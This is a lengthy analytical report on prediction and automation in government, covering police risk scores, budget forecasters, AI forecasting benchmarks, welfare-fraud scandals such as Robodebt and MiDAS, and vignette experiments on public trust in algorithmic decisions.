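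The scores may still be useful. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that in November 2024, about 85% of the more than 100,000 women with active cases were in the groups rated as facing little risk. If the share was similar in earlier years, that 85% accounted for 56% of the deaths and the other 15% for 44%, which would make a woman with a higher score about four and a half times as likely to be killed. The true difference in danger may be larger, because women with higher scores also had more protection. Women with low scores still need more than reassurance, because they account for more than half of the deaths.

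Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, but they accept it about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes that this leaves the decision to an algorithm. That is unproven, because nobody has compared these officers with officers who don't see the score. Still, bail judges in the American studies agreed with their tools far less often. Officers have little basis for disagreeing with the score without training in this kind of violence, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few have that training and that some rely on the result blindly.

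Eticas, an auditing organisation, had offered Spain's interior ministry a free and confidential audit several times since 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but never acted on it, so Eticas audited the system from outside by reverse engineering it and interviewing women with the help of the Ana Bella Foundation. Only 35% of these women had been told their score. Eticas also found that the system gave systematically lower scores to women without children who were later killed, and it argues that the questions give too little weight to psychological violence. An outside audit can identify problems like these, but it can't measure the system's error rates without the ministry's case data. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the ministry has seldom given academics access to those data.

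### Avon and Somerset

The police force for Avon and Somerset, in south-west England, built at least 23 predictive models, including models for burglary and missed court dates. Wilding and Burgess investigated them for WIRED and Liberty Investigates in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (2026), using hundreds of pages of public records. Liberty Investigates' parent organisation, the campaign group Liberty, supports a Bristol resident's legal action against the force.

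In 2016, the force and Bristol City Council launched a database that came to hold records on almost half a million people, including police intelligence, mental health records and whether a child received free school meals. A police data scientist used it to build a model to predict which children were at risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have been abused, and the model searched for children with similar characteristics. A second model, introduced in 2019, predicted criminal exploitation.

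Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who led the joint team, recalls that most children with the highest scores already had social workers. "Most of the output told you what you already knew," he said. The models then got worse when the force began relying on police records alone, which cover victims and offenders but not the school and family problems used in the earlier version. The force had wanted to score children in all five council areas it covers but could not get the other councils to share their data, so it stopped using Bristol's as well.

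Council staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than people who had committed burglaries. Another used to check all 30 names on the list but gradually stopped because it took too long. Staff described the models as "not fit for operational use", and the council had stopped using them by June 2023. Neither the council nor the police seems to have kept a record of that decision.

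Social Finance, a non-profit organisation that reviewed the project for two councils in 2023, found the shared database useful to child protection staff but called the risk models the weakest element. It wanted to test them, but nobody could find the source code or the list of variables, so no one can now tell which children the models missed or wrongly flagged.

The force also released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models. Eticas, which reviewed them for WIRED, found that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, a burglary model was right about fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged. Because burglars are rare, such flags could still be informative, but they would be a poor reason to treat anyone as a suspect. The force says it never deployed this model, and that an automated audit kept scoring it from an old file that nobody had deleted. If so,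 the model harmed nobody, but nobody was acting on the audit results the force collected.

Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) lists nine models. The one for general reoffending has an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 76% and a sensitivity of 34%, so it misses about two in three of the people who offend. The high accuracy means little, because these figures imply that only about 1% of the people it scores offend, and predicting that no one would offend would also be about 99% accurate.

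Another model, for violent reoffending by adults, is listed as finding 99.6% of reoffenders with 98.5% precision. No tool used in courts comes close to this. These results are more likely to come from test data that contain traces of the offences the model is meant to predict, such as a field that officers fill in afterwards, than from near-perfect prediction. The list also gives the general model a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71. This measure combines all four kinds of right and wrong prediction, and the model's other figures imply about 0.50. The figures may come from different tests, but a reader can't tell. An outside expert should check results like these before anyone relies on them.

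Avon and Somerset Police says that its models only support officers' decisions, and that it updates or turns off models with problems. It is now looking for an independent party to review its models. On its *Data science* page, the force states that none of its analytics assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime, which is hard to reconcile with a model it describes as predicting the "risk of reoffending". The force also says there that an ethics group reviews each product, but a spokesperson told WIRED that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue.

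The council says that analytics never replaced professional judgement. Davies thinks any harm was minimal because his staff neither understood nor valued the scores and so didn't rely on them. This is plausible, but it implies that the models achieved very little despite using so much sensitive data. He believes the database itself helped to protect children. But Debbie Watson, who leads research on the project at the University of Bristol, thinks the scores seriously affected some young people.

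### An invented football match and a national AI centre

West Midlands Police made a simpler mistake with a general-purpose AI assistant. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa after the force advised that there was a high risk of disorder. The force's evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that Microsoft's Copilot had made up. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee reported that the force used this unverified output to help justify the ban.

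The officers made the prediction themselves, using a false fact that Copilot had supplied. This mistake is easier to prevent than a bad risk score, because anyone could have checked a fixture list in a minute. A rule that officers must verify every factual claim would probably have caught it, but would do little to catch a bad score if nobody can find the formula behind it.

In June 2026, the UK government launched PoliceAI, a £75 million centre to help bring AI tools to the 43 police forces of England and Wales. The College of Policing, which sets standards for those forces, hosts the centre. The college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset in 2019, when he announced that predictive analytics would drive every part of the force within a year. He now says the college is examining about 100 tools and will spread the ones that pass rigorous tests. In its *Predictive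 policing* campaign, Liberty calls for independent testing before any police use, a ban on tools that nobody can audit, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions that involve AI.

Marsh's plan depends on what counts as a rigorous test, and a centre whose job is to spread AI tools has some incentive to pass them. Independent evaluators should therefore run the tests. PoliceAI could at least let them run much larger trials than were possible in Shreveport or Philadelphia. If 200 police districts across many forces took part, half could patrol areas chosen by software and the other half could patrol areas chosen from an ordinary crime map for the same number of hours. Such a trial would show whether the forecasts themselves reduce crime. Each force would have to keep its code and data so that the evaluators could check them.

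## Inquiries and case reports on predictions in government

Forecasters who advise parliaments on budgets work under much closer scrutiny than police forces, which can run a model for years before anyone outside checks it. Budget forecasts also have a formal place in politics. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which the US Congress created in 1974, estimates how nearly every bill approved by a full committee would change federal spending and revenue. It publishes about a thousand estimates a year and makes no recommendations.

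CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the agency's estimates as advisory. They can still affect whether a bill may proceed, because congressional rules forbid some measures that would increase the deficit, and a member can invoke those rules by raising a *point of order*. The budget committees decide which numbers count for this purpose, and they need not use CBO's.

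### Changing the baseline instead of the forecast

In June 2025 this arrangement came under strain. Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A procedure called reconciliation requires only a simple majority, but it restricts provisions that would add to long-run deficits. Republicans wanted to use it to make permanent the 2017 tax cuts, which under existing law would expire that December.

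The cost of extending a tax cut depends on the baseline used, even when the predicted revenue is the same. Suppose a cut that reduces revenue by $300 billion a year is about to expire. Extending it for ten years costs $3 trillion compared with current law, under which it ends, but nothing compared with current policy, under which it continues.

CBO estimated that the bill would add $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, but would save $508 billion compared with the baseline the Republicans preferred (Dillard, *Republicans Vote to Mask $3.8 Trillion of Trump Tax Bill Costs*). Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, chose the second baseline for the tax provisions. When the choice was challenged, the presiding officer ruled that the Budget Act required him to use the committee's numbers. Asked whether the Senate had ever enforced these rules on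 a reconciliation bill using a baseline other than current law, he said no (Congressional Record, 2025). Graham replied that the Senate had voted to give him this power, and that earlier chairmen had adjusted baselines for a farm bill and for Head Start, a programme for young children. The Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47 and then passed the bill 51–50 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025).

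The senators departed from CBO's forecast by redefining the question, so nobody had to show that the forecast was wrong, and a more accurate one would not have changed the ruling. But they did this in public, with both estimates available and their opponents quoting the larger one on the Senate floor.

CBO also publishes its mistakes. CBO (2026) reports that its June 2024 projection for 2025, adjusted for later legislation, was 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending. These errors partly cancelled out, so the deficit projection was wrong by only 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average of 1.1% in the past. More than a third of the revenue error came from customs duties, which raised $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion, almost entirely because the government raised tariffs after CBO made its projection. CBO does not try to predict such decisions, so its record understates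 how well it forecasts what it does try to predict.

An estimate of a single bill's effect on the budget is much harder to check than a projection of total revenue, because once the bill becomes law, nobody can observe what the budget would have been without it.

### Britain's official forecaster

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a stronger position. It forecasts the economy and the public finances at least twice a year, and the government adopts its forecasts as official. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only two other national bodies of this kind, in Belgium and the Netherlands, produce their governments' official forecasts. The OBR has a legal right to the government information it needs. The committee, made up of MPs, can veto the appointment or dismissal of the three people who run the OBR.

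HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) makes the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) the default for ministers, who may disagree with a forecast but must explain why to Parliament. The OBR also judges whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal rules, one of which requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30. If ministers announce measures worth at least 1% of GDP that no OBR forecast has included, the OBR must publish its own costing without waiting to be asked. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, but the OBR can reject the claim that there is an emergency if it reasonably disagrees.

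The chancellor can also suspend the fiscal rules after a severe economic shock, once the OBR has given its assessment, or rewrite them through a formal process. Eight chancellors have set rules since 2010.

By law, the OBR has to assess its own accuracy every year. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but the actual figure was £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the gap to higher spending, partly because inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected and partly because a new government decided to spend more. Like the American tariffs, the new government's decision was a political choice that the forecast deliberately left out.

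Errors of this size cause trouble when a rule depends on one number. City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves’ fiscal rules* puts the OBR's margin of error at nearly £50 billion, much more than the margin chancellors usually leave themselves. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £50 billion. A forecast surplus of £10 billion then means a 58% chance of an actual surplus, and a forecast of £20 billion means a 66% chance. A chancellor who cut £10 billion from public services to double her margin from £10 billion to £20 billion would raise the chance of a surplus by only about eight percentage points. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* recommends much larger buffers that reflect the forecast errors. It also rejects the common complaint that the OBR polices the government, since the government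 remains free to disagree with the OBR and set policy accordingly.

That is true in law, but disagreeing can be costly if lenders trust the forecaster more than the minister. In *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the Treasury Committee warned against blaming the OBR for hard choices. It recommended that the OBR keep its present role and add a ten-year forecast.

### How well AI systems forecast political and economic events

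Both offices rely on economic models and the judgement of their staff. General-purpose AI systems have recently become a serious alternative source of forecasts. Their forecasts are usually compared with those of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continually updated test, compares AI systems' forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters and the public.

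In November 2025, the *AIA Forecaster* technical report described a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but noted that the benchmark is relatively easy. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found several models at that level. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, because comparing forecasters who answered different questions two years apart takes a lot of statistical adjustment.

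A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of bots against the professionals. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
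| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1, compared with −0.3 for the ten best. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate open competition, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

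On questions of this kind, the best AI systems are about as good as the best people and much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Neither the AI systems nor the people seem to add much where a betting market already exists. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat the market price it had been shown.

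A finance ministry mostly needs conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if it raises a tax with what will happen otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there believe that the systems have improved but still trail the top superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure within months. Like prices in futarchy's markets, even good conditional forecasts could mislead about a policy's effect, because its adoption can be a sign of conditions that also affect the outcome. Tournament questions resolve within months, so success on them is only indirect evidence that a system can forecast a budget five or ten years ahead.

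There is little public evidence of governments basing decisions on these systems, and the best-documented uses so far are private. FutureSearch, one of the companies with a bot in the Metaculus Cup, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio of bets. A ministry that wanted to base decisions on these systems could copy the rules the OBR works under, including its yearly report on its errors and the minister's duty to explain any disagreement.

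### What an inquiry can establish

The worst documented failures of automated government have happened to benefit claimants, who usually can't argue with a forecast they dislike as senators and chancellors can. These failures are known mainly through court cases, parliamentary inquiries and journalism. Unlike field trials, these sources can trace a decision from the computer's output to the letter a claimant receives, and courts and inquiries can compel officials to explain what they knew.

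Inquiries and case reports are a poor guide to how often systems fail. Suppose 100 agencies use fraud-detection systems and ten of the systems do serious harm. If investigators examine eight of those ten and two of the other 90, 80% of the published cases will describe serious harm, although the failure rate is 10%. Published cases can also understate the failure rate, because some failures never come to light.

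### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to justify it afterwards. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation of why it had selected a file.

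A high score led only to a check, and the disaster came from how the authority acted on the results. If a parent could not document every cost, or had not paid her full contribution, the authority demanded the entire year's benefit back. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and the parent could prove she had paid €900 of the remaining €1,000. She might then owe €9,000 because of a €100 gap. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them a payment plan. Families lost their homes and jobs.

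Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the state has since recognised many more. Some cases arose without the model, when officials suspected a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of every family that used it. Without the model, the same rules would still have ruined people, but probably different people and fewer from minorities.

Several safeguards should have stopped this. A legal adviser at the tax authority warned in 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her memo. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year. The country's highest administrative court, which heard parents' appeals, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020)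 that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed legislators and judges as well as officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

An appeal can correct a system's output only if the judge is willing to question the rule that turns that output into a penalty. In this case, a parent who proved that her score was absurd could still have owed the money.

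### The SyRI ruling

A second Dutch system, SyRI, combined work, benefits, tax, housing and other records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing fraud. Public bodies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A flag could lead to an investigation and stayed on a register for up to two years, but it did not end anyone's benefits.

Civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state over SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, so the judges could not check whether the model was discriminatory, and people who were flagged had no way to contest the flag. The court accepted that governments may use new technology to fight fraud, but objected to the lack of transparency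 and safeguards. The state did not appeal.

This challenge succeeded without anyone having to prove that a particular flag was wrong. That made it much more effective than the parents' individual appeals, but it needed organisations with the money and expertise to contest the whole system.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule to estimate people's past earnings. It made no forecasts and used no machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office reported only annual income. When tax and benefit records disagreed and the person did not supply payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

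A man might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system averages his $26,000 over the whole year and counts $1,000 as income in each fortnight he claimed benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight and bills him for $5,850 that he does not owe.

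The rule is accurate for people with steady earnings. People who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim unemployment benefits, so the government was applying the rule mostly to people for whom it was inaccurate.

Before the scheme, staff normally obtained the missing details from employers. Under the scheme, claimants had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old, and failing to reply counted against them. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission later investigated the scheme and heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

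The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt in this way, but the proposal that reached the cabinet omitted this advice. Tribunal members set some debts aside. The department complied with those rulings without appealing, so they stayed unpublished and set no binding precedent, and the system kept sending the same letters to other people. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, when one woman's case was about to test this in the Federal Court.

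The department saw each lost appeal as an isolated error. If it had counted how often people who produced payslips owed less than the system had calculated, it would have found the flaw within months.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records, and a mismatch could start a fraud case without any human involvement:

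1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information.
2. If no answer arrived within ten days, or if the answers fitted certain patterns, the system recorded a finding of fraud.
3. The claimant then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, with interest.
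4. After the deadline for appeals, which was 30 days, the state could take money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone between October 2013 and August 2015, and reversed 93% of them. Wider estimates put the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000, some of whom went bankrupt.

In this report's terms, the fraud findings had a precision of about 7%. MiDAS could detect mismatches between two records reasonably well, but fraud requires intent, which the records did not measure. A misunderstood question or an employer's typing error produced the same mismatch as a lie. Like Robodebt, MiDAS also sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked.

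Many people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took their money, and by then it was too late to appeal. In the agency's files, their failure to respond looked like confirmation. The agency also reversed a large share of the fraud findings that staff had helped make, so adding a person to the process would not have been enough. The agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes, since the penalties brought in millions of dollars. It stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, after a federal lawsuit, and Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle another case.

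### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a system meant to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. The city left out nationality and gender, chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, consulted outside experts, and tested the system for bias before using it on anyone. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in a 2025 investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, carried out with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

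The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. Developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, which largely removed the difference in testing. The city then ran a pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications, in which the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications with real problems. The city abandoned the model in November 2023.

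A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from the start, partly because they doubted that fraud was common enough to justify it. The pilot did not settle that objection, and a more accurate model would not have either. But the pilot showed that a bias test on old data can be wrong about new applicants, which is a strong reason to require a live trial that could really end the project. The cost was small compared with that of the Dutch tax authority's mistakes. This case is unusually well documented because the city let journalists examine the model. Other agencies may have quietly dropped similar systems, and a few may be running good ones that nobody has written about.

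### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that January as an assistant that helped citizens obtain documents on a government website.

The virtual minister's legal powers were much more modest than its title suggests. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Albania's constitution assumes that ministers are people, and a computer program cannot take an oath, answer to parliament or face prosecution. Rama's announcement described a gradual transfer of decisions about tenders but did not specify which would take effect without an official's approval.

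The power of such a system depends on who writes the criteria for a tender, whether an official can change the system's ranking of the bids, and where a losing company can appeal. Whoever controls the software and its inputs could also favour a bidder, and would be harder to catch than a minister who took a bribe. In December 2025, the director of the state agency that developed Diella was placed under house arrest in an investigation into suspected tender-rigging.

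## Surveys and vignette experiments on public trust

People might believe the Albanian prime minister's promise that an AI minister would make public tenders free of corruption and still think a machine should not decide their case. Researchers mostly study such reactions with *vignette experiments*, in which each participant reads a short story about a decision and rates how fair it was. A human makes the decision in some versions, a machine in others, and in some studies the two make it together. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a clear difference between the groups' average ratings must come from the change in the story.

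Most of these studies measure people's views on *procedural fairness*, which concerns how an institution reaches a decision rather than what it decides. In earlier research, people who considered a procedure fair were more likely to accept the result and obey the law.

### Machine judges seem less fair

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, told 1,710 Americans about a man seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. In every version he lost, and the decision-maker, either a human or an algorithm, was described as highly competent. Participants still rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human's on a 7-point scale. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points.

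The gap was about as large for the refund as for the prison sentence, although a machine seems better suited to finding a smudge on a lens than to weighing blame. Ratings depended more on the kind of case than on the kind of judge. Human decisions averaged 3.6 points in the refund story, 4.6 in the bail story and 5.0 in the sentencing story. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though the stories differed in many other ways.

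They also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In the hearings before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An understandable decision followed a flowchart that he could retrace to see how much each factor mattered. These are the average ratings in the second experiment:

| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
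| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Both features made the algorithm seem fairer, so people did not regard a hearing before a machine as pointless. An algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither. This comparison is relevant to overloaded offices that currently offer claimants neither. But the features improved the perceived fairness of human judges at least as much, so they did not narrow the gap between a human and a machine following the same procedure.

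The researchers estimated how much of the gap could be explained by different beliefs about the judge. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29%, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, whether it understood John's perspective for 12%, and whether he felt he had a say for only 2%. About 70% of the gap would therefore remain if people thought both judges equally accurate, which casts doubt on the researchers' inference that the gap could disappear as machines prove their accuracy. The method also assumes that beliefs about accuracy influence fairness ratings, but someone who simply dislikes machine judges might rate them low on both.

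Reasons that address the person's own case may have a greater effect. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany decisions about refugees, daycare places and university admission. Some participants saw only the result, while others also read that it followed "applicable regulations" or saw the general criteria. The most detailed versions explained how the criteria applied to the applicant, or what would have had to be different for the applicant to succeed.

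These individual reasons raised ratings more than the general criteria did. They raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. This supports the kind of explanation that EU law now requires. However, the researchers wrote the reasons as examples and participants could not check them, so a false reason might have been just as reassuring.

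### Putting a human back in charge

Few courts are considering machines that decide alone, so Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a human who reads an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this removed the fairness gap, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation.

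Two other studies found much the same. In Demir, Rose and colleagues' *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people rated an AI judge less fair than a human, but rated a human working with AI about as fair as a human alone. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2022), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked people about policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They gave the lowest ratings to decisions by a machine alone and the highest to those in which an official used the machine's prediction but always did a separate analysis. They seemed to care little whether a human did all the work or usually relied on the machine.

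Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that a small penalty for using AI remained. They recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. In every version, a human judge relied on expertise, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. Participants also picked words to describe what they had read, which were scored as the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones.

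| Judge relied on | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Procedural fairness (1 to 5) | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI only | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The disagreement with the follow-up is only about whether a little of the gap remains when the judge keeps an active role. In both studies, most of it disappears. Demir's experiment can't settle the question. If it divided participants equally among three versions, it would miss a difference as small as Fine's about three times in four.

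The first two columns may also understate how much people cared. Most of the questions behind them were about judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial, and one short story is unlikely to change those views. The words people chose to describe the judge in the story changed much more. A real judge who handed every decision to a tool might lose a lot of respect before surveys detected any change in attitudes towards the courts.

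Public trust may depend on which tasks are automated as well as on how much automation is used. In 2021, fewer than 300 people in Lithuania answered a survey about four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. They thought a medium level of automation would give the fairest results in gathering information, and preferred less in the other three stages. Lawyers wanted even less automation than other respondents did in carrying out the decision. The respondents were mostly people the researchers could easily reach, so the percentages cannot be generalised to the whole country. Risk scores are used to analyse information, a stage where respondents wanted less automation than in gathering it.

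### A token human

If people approve of a procedure simply because a human has the final say, an institution can win their approval without protecting anyone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call this *human-washing*.

In a hypothetical benefits system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an official who spends half an hour on each file catches 40 errors, and one who spends two minutes catches four. The thorough review takes 500 hours in total and the brief one takes 33. If the public considers both equally fair, the agency gains no approval from the thorough review, even though the extra 467 hours would save 36 more people from a wrong decision. Those people would notice the difference, but they are too few to affect a national survey.

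Approving of a brief review can be reasonable, because a human with final authority can stop an absurd result and somebody can be held accountable for the outcome. The experiments may also exaggerate people's indifference to how thorough the review is. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, in which each participant assessed only one procedure, so those who read about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. If the same people saw both reviews and the number of errors each one catches, they might rate them very differently.

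An agency should not use public approval as evidence that its safeguards work. Michigan's unemployment agency had to reverse many fraud findings that its staff had helped make, and a survey about human involvement would not have revealed the problem. Evidence about safeguards has to come from records of how officials handle their cases.

### Race, politics and the human alternative

Human involvement reassures some groups more than others. In the 2026 follow-up, giving a human the final say closed the whole gap between human and machine judges among White and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals. The earlier version of the study had also found a smaller gap among Black participants than among White ones.

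One plausible explanation is that people compare the machine with the officials they expect to meet, so a judge's approval does little to reassure someone who expects judges to be unfair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser that fits this explanation. Black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer when a photograph suggested that the local force had few Black officers.

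Fine's results fit less well. Her Black participants gave judges slightly higher legitimacy ratings than White participants did (3.30 compared with 3.21). These figures combine all three versions of the story, including the one without AI, and the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race. The result is therefore about judges, although Fine and colleagues interpret it as greater openness to AI. It may also partly reflect who joins online survey panels, since national surveys usually find less trust in courts among Black Americans.

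Fine and colleagues also found that people who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and that this link was stronger among Black participants. Judges might therefore influence public opinion by endorsing a tool. But the researchers did not vary what participants believed about judges, so participants may have assumed that judges share their views.

People also disagree about fairness when an algorithm favours marginalised groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one of them about bail. Participants of every background liked an algorithm that ignored group membership and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. When an algorithm was more likely to recommend release for members of historically marginalised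 groups, participants from racial minorities rated it as highly as the neutral one, while those from the majority rated it as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups.

Telling participants that the bail system was unjust did not change their opinions, partly because they disagreed about who was marginalised. A court choosing between equal precision and equal error rates should therefore not expect to settle the question with a survey.

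### Does greater accuracy win approval?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that beliefs about accuracy partly explained the ratings in their experiment. They cite vignette studies by Wang in which information about a bail procedure's accuracy affected how fair people thought it was. They also cite a study by Harrison and colleagues in which people's dislike of bail algorithms also depended on whether false positives fell more heavily on one group. A highly accurate predictor would probably gain some approval, but less if its few mistakes fell mostly on one group.

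Participants in such studies have to take the accuracy figure as given. Outside an experiment, people may doubt an agency's figures, sometimes rightly, or misunderstand them. If the predicted outcome is rare, an agency may gain more approval by advertising a system as "95% accurate" than by publishing its much lower precision.

Context can also reverse the usual preference for human decisions. In other studies that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, students considered an algorithm fairer than a university admissions committee, and people in one study preferred automated decisions when the consequences were severe. In their own experiment, participants rated decisions lower in policing than in school admissions or refugee placement, even when humans made them, so distrust of a policing algorithm may partly be distrust of the police.

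Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found a similar connection in a review of 251 studies of public attitudes. People tended to be more sceptical of AI in security and surveillance than in medical diagnosis, and their trust in an institution could substitute for trust in its AI. If that is right, a distrusted police force will not gain much trust by buying a better model. But nearly 60% of the studies were surveys and only 12% were survey experiments. Surveys can show that people who trust the police also trust police technology, but they cannot establish whether one kind of trust causes the other.

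### What judges themselves think

Judges, whose use of AI affects what the public sees of it, also have reservations. In the December 2025 survey of US federal judges, which had a response rate of 22.3%, Jaitley and colleagues found respondents almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI. Many saw possible gains in efficiency but also worried about invented citations and losing their own skills.

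Random selection doesn't correct for the 390 judges who did not reply. The share of AI users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could easily differ from the 62% among respondents by more than the usual margin of error. The survey was also about AI tools for judicial work, so it doesn't show how judges feel about risk scores.

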